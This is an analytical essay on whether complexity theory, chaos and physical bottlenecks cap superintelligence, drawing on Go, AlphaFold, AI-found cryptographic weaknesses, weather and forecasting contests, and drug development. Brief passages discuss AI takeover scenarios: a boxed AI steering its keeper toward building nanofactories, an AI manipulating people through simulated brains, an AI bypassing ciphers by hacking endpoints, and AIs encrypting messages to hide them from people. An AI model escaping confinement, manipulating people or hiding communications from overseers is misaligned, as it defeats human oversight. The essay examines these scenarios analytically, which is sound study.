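Even a slightly better solution can be worth a lot. Suppose a shipping company has $100 million a year in revenue and $97 million in costs. If better route planning cuts its costs by 1%, its profit rises from $3 million to $3.97 million, almost a third. In a race, someone who finishes a fraction of a second ahead may take the whole prize.

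Small advantages also accumulate over many steps. If a project requires 100 steps and a team gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the project without a mistake 37% of the time. A team that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so 90% of the time. In chess, the program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016, while the highest rating that world champion Magnus Carlsen had reached was 2882. The rating formula predicts that Komodo would score 94% against him in single games. If we ignore draws and treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

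Compounding also has limits. The shipping company's rivals may buy the same software, and competition may then force them all to pass the savings on to customers. A leader can pull away only if it reinvests its gains faster than others can copy it.

Gwern argues that billions of AIs would change society enormously even if each were only as capable as a person. A world-class Go player needs at least 15 years of training, but anyone who has a trained Go program can copy it to another computer.

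He also points out that diminishing returns have not kept humans weak. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before. Yet humans have gone to the Moon and driven many species extinct. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap between people and cats reflects thousands of years of culture as well as brain size. A person who grew up without language or inherited knowledge would achieve very little.

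### Go and protein folding

Both sides of the debate have used Go and protein folding as examples of hard problems, and AI has surpassed people at both.

Deciding who would win a game of Go with perfect play is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE when the board can be any size. Even on an ordinary board, lazygraduatestudent would not be surprised if a quantum computer made from the entire galaxy could not work out the exact result from a random position. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 without working out exact results. Its neural networks picked out a few promising moves and estimated who was ahead, so it examined only a tiny fraction of the possible games. According to Gwern, by 2018 a human working with a Go program added nothing to its strength.

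A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape. Naam described some important cases of protein folding as exponentially difficult. Finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in simplified models that place the chain on a grid. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, and by 2022 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

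The NP-hard problem covers every possible amino acid chain, and AlphaFold didn't solve it. Natural proteins are a special subset that fold quickly, because a chain that took a million years to find its shape would be useless to a cell. AlphaFold learned from known structures and from comparisons between related proteins, so it could predict the final shape without trying every alternative.

The two cases show that people won't necessarily keep up with an AI on a problem just because it is NP-hard. They are weaker evidence about tasks in general, because Go has exact rules that let a program practise against itself millions of times, and AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. An AI may not find such good shortcuts where it has neither a perfect simulator nor a large collection of solved examples.

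### When a near miss is worthless

Approximation doesn't help with breaking a good cipher. AES, the most widely used cipher for two parties who share a secret key, has a version with 128-bit keys. An attacker who guesses 127 of the bits correctly gets gibberish, with no sign of how close the guess was, so he can't improve it step by step as a planner improves a route. Cryptographers also try to make nearly every key hard to find, so the attacker can't count on an easy case.

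More hardware doesn't help much either. Even at Landauer's minimum energy, trying every 128-bit key would take the yearly output of about 31 one-gigawatt power stations, and real chips would need far more. The same ideal search through 256-bit keys would use the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10²² years.

Cryptography was lazygraduatestudent's main example of something a superintelligence might be unable to do. Suppose two people build simple devices that contain only a text editor and an encryption program, and connect them by a wire. An eavesdropper would have to break the encryption or get hold of a device. Gwern agreed that an AI could not find an AES key by brute force, but he expected it to bypass the cipher. Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the US National Security Agency routinely bypassed encryption by hacking the computers at either end. An AI might exploit a programming error,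 or send a drone to pick up the signals a keyboard gives off.

They were partly answering different questions. The two devices show that the AI is not all-powerful, but they don't show that people would be safe in practice, since almost nobody communicates this way.

In 2026, AI began to find flaws in the mathematics of the codes themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, writes that HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find a hidden symmetry in it. For the smallest test version, the symmetry cut the work of finding a key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers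 cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack took 3 hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. HAWK's designers later withdrew it from the US government's process for choosing new standards.

AES held up much better. With a 128-bit key, the cipher scrambles data in ten rounds. Claude made an existing attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack was still impractical and the full cipher was unaffected.

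In November, Anthropic presented a quantum attack on certain lattice problems, geometric puzzles that underlie several of the new post-quantum cryptography standards. Its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial as one measure of the lattice's size increases. But Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the standards use fixed sizes far below those at which the attack becomes useful. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest standard keys this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The theory makes these real cases look easier than they are, whereas it makes real cases of the travelling salesman problem look harder.

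More serious findings followed in December. The NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption after private warnings from AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the new standards, but they brought forward the upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

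These events undermine Adams's main example. He wrote that serious people are mostly not worried that strong AI will make cryptography obsolete, because complexity theory is so solid. The theorems of complexity theory are solid, but the security of everyday ciphers depends on unproved conjectures, and a cleverer attacker may discover that one of them is false.

Some encryption may still hold against a superintelligence. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without special algebraic structure. Some of its results strengthened the theoretical case for them. These results are encouraging, but one company's failure to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists.

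### Chosen inputs and guaranteed answers

An opponent who chooses the inputs can make the worst case common. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, usually needs about 28 million comparisons to sort a million items. But someone who knows how a simple version of the program works can arrange the items so that it needs 500 billion, which may be enough to make a website stop responding. The programmer can defend against this by randomly shuffling the items first. Many problems have no such simple defence, so good average performance is less reassuring in a conflict than in ordinary work.

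The Unique Games Conjecture is unproven, but if true, it would limit what approximation can guarantee. Suppose a museum wants to put cameras at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a camera at one or both ends. A simple method is to pick any corridor without a camera, put one at each end, and repeat. The corridors it picks never share a junction, and any solution needs at least one camera for each of them, so the method uses at most twice as many cameras as necessary.

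Mathematicians had long wondered whether a fast method could guarantee a better result. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) reports that, without the conjecture, they had proved only that it is NP-hard to guarantee less than about 1.41 times the minimum. With the conjecture proved, guaranteeing any fixed factor below 2 is NP-hard. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) lists this problem among several for which the conjecture gives an exact limit. It also cites Prasad Raghavendra's result that essentially every problem of satisfying many constraints at once has such a limit.

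If P ≠ NP, even a superintelligence could not find a fast method with a better guarantee than one people already have, which can be described in two sentences. This limit applies only to the guarantee, and a program might still quickly find the smallest possible number of cameras for a real floor plan.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Another argument for an early limit comes from the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods that search for the best of many options, such as the highest point on a map. If you average over every possible way of assigning heights to the points, all methods that never check a point twice do equally well, including choosing points at random.

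To see why, suppose a map has three points, each either high or low, so there are eight possible maps. Whatever you find at the first point you check, four maps remain, and each of the other two points is high in exactly two of them, so you have no reason to check one before the other.

The theorem gives equal weight to all possible maps, and nearly all of them look like static on an old television. On real maps, neighbouring points usually have similar heights, so a climber who keeps walking uphill will do better than one who jumps about at random, at least until she reaches the top of a hill. If the theorem's conclusion applied to our world, people would be no better at solving problems than squirrels or random guessing.

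The writer Kevin Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel rely on a looser version. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* summarises their view that a mind which improves at one skill must get worse at another, so a "do everything" mind loses to specialists. Kelly asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. The post replies that people who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at others. It adds that brains also have to save energy, keep fragile cells alive and navigate a social group, and an AI could give up those abilities in exchange for better reasoning.

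The correlation between human abilities is weak evidence, since good health could improve several at once even if a designer would face trade-offs between them. The point about the brain's other duties is stronger. Kelly is right that a specialised program often does more with a given amount of computing power, but a general AI can write or run that program when it needs one. The trade-offs he describes don't imply that the limit is near human level.

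### Limits that people share

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's observation that if P ≠ NP, the resulting limits plausibly apply to brains as well as to electronic computers. The limits alone therefore don't prove that people will keep up with machines. Aaronson also says that a proof that P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

A shared limit could still keep AIs and humans close in ability. The commenter lazygraduatestudent had argued that it doesn't matter if an AI can't play Go perfectly, because humans can't either. Gwern replied that AIs and people could then still be equally powerful. Complexity theory can't rule that out. Doing so requires evidence that the AI's imperfect methods are much better than people's, which Go provides.

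The commenter also suggested that people might be able to understand anything an AI does if it were slowed down by a factor of about a million. A person with enough time, pencils and paper can in theory carry out any computation, but following one day of the AI's reasoning would take more than 2,700 years. Gwern compared this to giving an ant galaxies of notebooks, because any understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. The 2026 proofs are an early test of whether people can understand an AI's work. The day after OpenAI released hundreds of them, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none had yet been understood by a human. Dana Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without help from AI. One day is too short to show whether people could eventually understand the proofs.

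Hard problems do favour whoever sets them. Encrypting a message takes a moment, while breaking a good cipher may take longer than the age of the universe. People can use encryption against an AI, and AIs can also use it to hide their messages from people.

Complexity theory gives good reason to doubt that an AI could solve every computable problem. It leaves open how large an advantage an AI could have, because this varies so much between tasks. An AI can gain almost nothing on the route through 1.9 million cities. In Go, the best humans turned out to play far below what was possible, despite thousands of years of study. Nobody has comparable measurements for running a company or planning a research programme. Gwern concludes that deriving limits on AI from computation would require connecting the performance of algorithms to results on real tasks, and then to economic, military or social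 outcomes.

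## What can be predicted about the world

The third premise of the strong claim is that a superintelligence can know or infer any fact. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. He wrote that if it could also analyse this data, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson quote this passage in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, which introduces a study of chaos by the research group AI Impacts. They argue that no intelligence in our universe could match Laplace's description.

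There are four main reasons why a real AI might not know something:

| Reason | Example | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | What a farmer said at breakfast on a particular day in 1300 | Look for surviving traces, if any exist |
| Imprecise measurement | The exact number of atoms in a coin | Design better instruments |
| Chaos | Whether it will rain in Lisbon a year from today | Extend the forecast a little, or predict averages |
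| Too much computation | The state of a complicated system after a trillion steps, when its rules and starting point are known | Find a shortcut or build faster hardware |

More computing power helps most with the last of these. It can't recover a conversation that left no trace.

### How small errors grow

Chaos makes imprecise measurement a much bigger problem. If you start two copies of a chaotic system in almost the same state, the difference between them grows roughly as

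error after time t = initial error × e^(λt)

until it is as large as the system allows. The number λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent, describes how fast errors grow. Rearranging the formula gives the time until a forecast becomes useless:

t = (1/λ) × ln(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

Better measurement extends a forecast very slowly, because the time a forecast stays useful grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. If errors double every day and a forecast is useful until its initial error has grown a thousandfold, it lasts about ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend it to about 20 days, and instruments a million times more precise to about 30.

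The value of λ varies enormously from system to system. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but errors take millions of years to grow much, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

For the atmosphere, even this formula may be too optimistic. Air moves in swirls of many sizes, and errors in the smaller ones grow faster and spread to the larger ones. If the first tenfold improvement in precision added four days to a forecast, the next might add two and the one after that one. If the gains kept halving, they would never total more than eight days. For this reason, meteorologists have long thought that detailed weather forecasts can't extend much beyond two weeks.

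### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts illustrates the growth of errors with a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces among three round discs on a flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to keep it there as long as possible. Each disc has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between discs is 5 centimetres.

Now compare two possible paths of the ball that are a tiny distance d apart:

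1. The paths meet the curved edge of a disc at slightly different places, where the angle of the surface differs by at least d/R.
2. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the paths leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R.
3. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. The table starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

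| Bounces | Error | About the size of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁰ metres | An atom |
| 4 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ metres | A virus |
| 8 | 0.04 millimetres | A fine hair |
| 12 | 2.4 centimetres | More than the radius of a disc |

After 12 bounces, the player can't tell whether the ball will hit or miss the next disc. The rules of the game are simple and fully known, so thinking harder doesn't help.

A machine that aimed to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. One that aimed a million times more precisely could predict about 12, which is only four times as many.

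Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a speed, but the limit is looser for heavier objects. An 80-gram ball could in theory have a position error of only about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. AI Impacts is therefore too strict when it says that the principle makes it impossible to position the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. But the extra precision would allow only about ten more bounces to be predicted, and in practice the jostling of atoms in the discs would spoil the prediction sooner.

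### Prediction and control

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to show that how far an AI can surpass people depends on the task. Most people can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so an AI can't do better. In chess, people play far below the best possible standard, and AI beats them easily. In pinball, neither people nor AIs can plan more than a few bounces ahead, so the ceiling on that skill is low.

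This rules out some stories about dangerous AI. In one, an AI confined to a box makes a remark that leads its keeper to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. That starts a long chain of events that ends with someone building nanofactories that can kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because it would pass through too many chaotic systems.

AI Impacts also applies the argument to brains. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and errors in predicting them typically grow in less than a second, so even the best possible copy of someone's brain would soon differ from the original in detail. An AI therefore might not be able to manipulate a person by testing thousands of sentences on a simulation of them to find one that works. This is only weak reassurance, because con artists manipulate people without simulating their brains.

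Critics accept the physics but point out that an agent only needs to predict what matters to its plan. A farmer who doesn't know when it will rain can build a reservoir. AI Impacts describes how professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. This keeps the ball away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic, so the players don't have to predict that motion.

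An agent can also steer with feedback. A cyclist can't predict every wobble of a long ride, but she can correct each one as it happens. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled a talk from about 1950 in which John von Neumann expected computers to let people predict the stable processes in the atmosphere and control the unstable ones. An unstable process responds strongly to a small disturbance, so von Neumann thought aircraft could steer the weather by releasing smoke in the right places.

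Dyson thought von Neumann was wrong because von Neumann didn't know about chaos. A small push usually moves a chaotic system onto another path that is just as unpredictable. But this objection applies mainly to a single push with no follow-up. An agent that keeps measuring and correcting the system can sometimes hold it near a chosen path with very small pushes. Some unstable systems can be stabilized without measurement. For example, a pendulum can balance upside down if you shake its pivot up and down fast enough.

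Control has limits too. An agent that loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses control of it, and small pushes are less effective if somebody else is pushing back. A person who makes decisions by tossing a coin is also hard to steer.

The two sides agree on a lot. The critics accept that no AI could be all-knowing. AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence could predict the statistics of many chaotic systems, such as average rainfall, and could far surpass people at many tasks. It also doubts an argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that humans aided by narrow AIs could compete with a superintelligence. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which chief executives and politicians had lower cognitive ability than doctors and lawyers, and infer that intelligence matters less for long-term goals. AI Impacts replies that other skills, such as charisma, could explain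 the data.

There is still disagreement about how often chaos would obstruct a useful plan. Chaos limits people too, yet they have built cities and eradicated smallpox. Showing that it would keep an AI near human level would require showing that people have already found most of the predictable patterns in the world, which chaos theory doesn't establish.

### Computational irreducibility

Some systems are hard to predict even for someone who knows their exact starting state. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. The cycle of weekdays is reducible, because you can calculate which day of the week it will be in a million days without counting through them.

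Wolfram's best-known example of an irreducible system is Rule 30. It starts with a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle, and a simple rule produces each new row from the one before. If a cell and its right neighbour were both white, the cell takes the colour its left neighbour had; otherwise, it takes the opposite colour. The resulting pattern is complicated, and the colours in its middle column look random. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* notes that nobody knows a way to predict a distant row without computing the rows before it, and that proving a system irreducible is usually difficult.

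Irreducibility means that a computer can't skip steps when predicting a system, but it can still carry them out faster than the real system does. Forecasters also rarely need every detail. Engineers, for example, can predict the pressure in a tyre without tracking individual air molecules. The same note suggests that protein folding may be irreducible, yet AlphaFold predicts the final shapes of many proteins without simulating how they fold.

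### What AI has done for weather forecasts

AI has extended how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather, which is a chaotic system. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model that predicts the path, strength and size of hurricanes and other tropical cyclones. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the usual rate of progress, that improvement would have taken about ten years. The model makes a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so forecasters can generate 1,000 possible futures for each storm and see how likely each outcome is.

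The model has also forecast new storms well. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that through 6 September its five-day forecasts of storm paths were up to 30% better than those of the US National Hurricane Center. It only matched the center on storm strength, and its forecasts sometimes jumped around from one run to the next. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in early October the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first favoured Louisiana.

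An extra day of warning can save many lives, but it is still only one day.

AI weather models are accurate partly because they leave things out. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigated their accuracy by testing four versions of a model called Pangu-Weather. Each version was trained to predict the weather a fixed time ahead, then use its own output as the next starting point. The version that moved forward 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead, while the one-hour version managed only 2.0 days.

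Their explanation is that the coarser data contain less of the small, fast motion in which errors grow quickest. A model can learn how small swirls usually affect large weather systems without tracking each swirl. The researchers found the same pattern in a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, where an AI trained on complete data made forecasts about seven times worse than one trained on coarse data.

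Some researchers think the two-week limit is wrong. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting data for an AI model called GraphCast until its forecasts matched the actual weather. With the best adjustments, it made useful forecasts for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary measurement errors, so Vonich and Hakim argue that large-scale weather must be predictable for at least that long.

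This is evidence, but it doesn't amount to a month-long forecast, because finding the right starting data required knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own faults. They cut its error four days ahead by 62%, but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, wasn't precise enough to optimise forecasts much beyond 14 days, and nobody can measure the whole atmosphere with the precision needed.

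Working out the past can be even harder than predicting the future. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained models to run the weather backwards and found that they were accurate for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Friction and mixing erase differences, so many different pasts lead to almost the same present, and Laplace's intelligence would need perfect data to tell them apart.

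### Forecasting human events

Politics and economics are harder to study than weather, because events rarely repeat and people react to forecasts. In a long study of political predictions, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at long-term forecasts than newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that making such long-term forecasts was impossible.

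Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project identified "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reports that they were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead. Sotala argues that an AI could do better by considering many more causes at once than a person can. He accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them.

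AI has since caught up, or nearly caught up, with the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by only 0.26 points per question, a margin that luck could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by about 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

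The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems scored about as well as superforecasters on the benchmark as a whole. The benchmark includes questions about statistics, such as stock prices, and questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but both points are fair. The institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. The contest Wilson describes is stronger evidence because people and AIs answered the same questions at the same time.

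Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems rely on market prices. An earlier model's forecasts correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had been given. None, including the superforecasters' median forecast, clearly beat it.

It is therefore hard to know how much forecasts can still improve. The market price may already be close to the best forecast that public information allows, or both people and AIs may be missing something. Markets are especially difficult to predict because traders who discover a pattern usually make it disappear by betting on it. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a start-up founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. If many AIs could do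 this reliably, it would show that forecasts can be much better than the market's, but one success story is weak evidence because founders whose AIs lost money have less reason to talk about it.

These contests mostly test short-term forecasts, so they provide little evidence about forecasts for the next decade. According to Metaculus, which runs the contest between people and AIs, all 297 scored questions in its spring 2026 tournament were to be settled within about five months.

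### How much an AI could learn from a falling apple

An AI that can't measure everything might still infer a lot from the data it has. Yudkowsky argued this in a 2008 story, "That Alien Message", in which people cleverer than us receive a few pictures from another universe, encoded in the changing brightness of the stars. They have years to study each picture. Eventually they work out the other universe's physics, realise they are living in a simulation there, and outwit the beings who run it.

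Yudkowsky also thinks that an ideal reasoner watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely theory.

Information theory gives some support to this idea. A yes-or-no observation can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so 30 well-chosen observations could pick out one theory from a billion. A single webcam frame contains millions of bits, and people probably fail to use most of the information in what they see.

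The main objection is that many theories fit the same observations. An observation can separate two theories only if they predict different results. For a fall of one metre, Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity give predictions that differ by roughly a billionth of a metre. One pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre, about a million times that difference, so the reasoner could think of both theories but couldn't tell from images of the falling apple which was right. Even AIXI, the ideal agent, keeps every program that fits its observations.

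Einstein's theory predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight about twice as much as Newton's theory did. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during a solar eclipse, and the measurements favoured Einstein. A superintelligence might have realised much sooner that this observation could distinguish the two theories, but it would still have needed someone to make the observation or an old photograph that happened to show the effect.

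Yudkowsky's argument is therefore more convincing about how quickly an AI could come up with good theories than about how quickly it could confirm them. An AI could also use the huge number of measurements people have already made, some of which may contain evidence nobody has noticed.

Past estimates of how much data a machine needs have sometimes been far too high. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. The method was to find a past day whose weather closely matched today's and assume that today's weather would develop the same way. Modern AI models need only about 40 years of data, because they learn general patterns and can apply what they learn in one region to another. They are much less reliable for storms or heatwaves more extreme than any in their training data.

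## Turning thought into physical action

After an AI designs a cure for a disease, somebody still has to make the drug, test it and give it to patients. The strong claim leaves out these delays because its fourth premise is that a superintelligence can turn a thought into a result at once.

A few actions are nearly instantaneous. Software can send a message or move money between accounts in a fraction of a second, and automated traders can buy and sell shares in less than a thousandth of a second. In 2012 a faulty program at the US firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped it. AI can also repair software quickly. Genewein and colleagues mention a case in which AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of Linux, a widely used operating system, then confirmed them and drafted repairs without human help.

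These actions are fast because every step happens inside a computer. Delays occur when any part of the work happens elsewhere. For example, the Linux repairs protect a computer only after its owner installs them.

### Returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied an idea from economics to such delays in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Adding more of one resource may achieve little if another is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains almost nothing by hiring pilots. Amodei treats intelligence as one such resource and suggests asking how much being smarter would help with a particular task, and how soon.

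He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't expect it to transform the world within days, but he rejects the view that it would add very little. He lists five factors that would hold it back. The last column of the table gives ways each might become less limiting, most of them his own examples.

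| Factor | Example | How it might loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones | Experiments on cells in a dish could replace some experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them | An AI could speed up the building of a larger particle accelerator |
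| Intrinsic complexity | Extra computing power extends forecasts of chaotic systems only slightly | Better instruments can make sense of complicated systems such as cells, but they help less with chaos |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and governments are slow to change | An AI could help to improve the system of clinical trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | They don't |

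Amodei expects these factors to restrict AI heavily at first but less over time, because an AI can work on the obstacles themselves.

His main evidence comes from biology, where he used to do research. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill matters more than luck or money. Many of the discoveries also seem to have come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

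He guesses from this that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit a century into one year, because researchers would still have to build equipment and repeat some experiments several times.

The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks. Biologists spent some of those 25 years reading the genomes of many bacteria and viruses, which gave them their first good clues to what CRISPR was for. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have lacked that data. CRISPR was also one of thousands of unexplained oddities, and its importance is easier to see in hindsight. On the other hand, Amodei's estimate could be too low for a superintelligence. He gives good reasons to expect delays, but he can't rule out that a much more capable AI would find a way round them.

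### Amdahl's law and research

Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster chips can finish a whole task, also applies to research. Suppose a project takes a time T, and the researchers spend a share p of it thinking and the rest on physical work or waiting. Now suppose thinking becomes S times as fast:

1. The physical work and waiting still take (1 − p)T.
2. The thinking now takes pT/S.
3. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

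total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/S)

However large S becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If researchers spend half their time thinking, even infinitely fast thinking would only double their pace. To get Amodei's tenfold speed-up from faster thinking alone, they would have to spend at least 90% of their time thinking. Most laboratory biologists would probably find that figure far too high.

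But the formula assumes that the researchers carry out the same experiments in the same order, and better thinking can change that. Suppose one of 1,000 water samples is contaminated and each test takes a week. Testing the samples one at a time could take 999 weeks. The laboratory could instead mix drops from half the samples, test the mixture, and keep halving the number of possible samples this way, which takes ten weeks.

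An even better plan needs only one week. The laboratory numbers the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepares ten mixtures at once. The first mixture contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second contains every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. Writing a 1 for each positive test and a 0 for each negative one, in order, then gives the contaminated sample's number.

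Better thinking made the project 999 times as fast. Amdahl's law would have predicted hardly any gain, because almost all of the original project was waiting. Finishing in less than a week would require inventing a quicker test.

Some experiments can't run side by side. Doctors who test a new drug on people for the first time start with a low dose and raise it only after the lower dose appears safe. A researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next also has to wait.

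### A new drug, calculated two ways

Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about the obstacles to medical progress, reports in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026) that clinical trials take about seven years and cost more than $1 billion per drug. If finding the drug and testing it in the laboratory takes another five years, the total is 12 years. The table compares two ways AI might shorten that time.

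| Case | Before trials | Trials and approval | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | 1 |
| AI makes the first stage instantaneous | 0 | 7 years | 7 years | 1.7 |
| The trials also go as fast as those of the COVID-19 vaccines | 0 | 9 months | 9 months | 16 |

The AI speedup assumed in the second row is optimistic, because much of the first stage consists of experiments on cells and animals. Even with that assumption, the whole process becomes less than twice as fast.

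The third row uses Amodei's figure for the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a lot of patients to tell whether it does more good than harm. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. If an AI designed much better drugs, they would also be quicker to test.

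The vaccines had unusual advantages. Millions of people were catching the disease, so researchers soon had enough cases to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Years of earlier research on related viruses let Moderna settle on its design within two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. Manufacturing and testing took nearly all the rest of the nine months, so an infinitely fast designer would have saved at most two days.

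A drug against ageing would be much harder to test, since a trial might have to follow people for decades to see whether they live longer. Amodei thinks the most important step may be to find a reliable early sign of ageing, such as a pattern in the blood, so that researchers can see within months whether a drug is working. They would have to show that the sign predicts how long people live. An AI could start with stored blood samples from people whose later health is known, but it would need new evidence that a drug that improves the sign also extends life.

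Faster thought could therefore speed up drug development by less than twofold or by more than tenfold, depending mainly on whether AI can produce drugs that need much less testing. There is little evidence so far on whether it can.

### The speed of sensors and actuators

An AI needs sensors, such as cameras and thermometers, to observe the world, and actuators, such as motors and valves, to change it. A company that runs experiments on request serves as both. Quinn (2026) argued in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics* that disagreements about how quickly AI could transform the world depend heavily on how fast sensors and actuators are in different fields.

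Quinn compares writing software with biochemistry. When an AI writes a program, a compiler turns it into a form the computer can run and reports any mistakes in detail within milliseconds. To test a new protein, the AI may have to pay a contractor to order it from a laboratory and wait days or weeks for the result.

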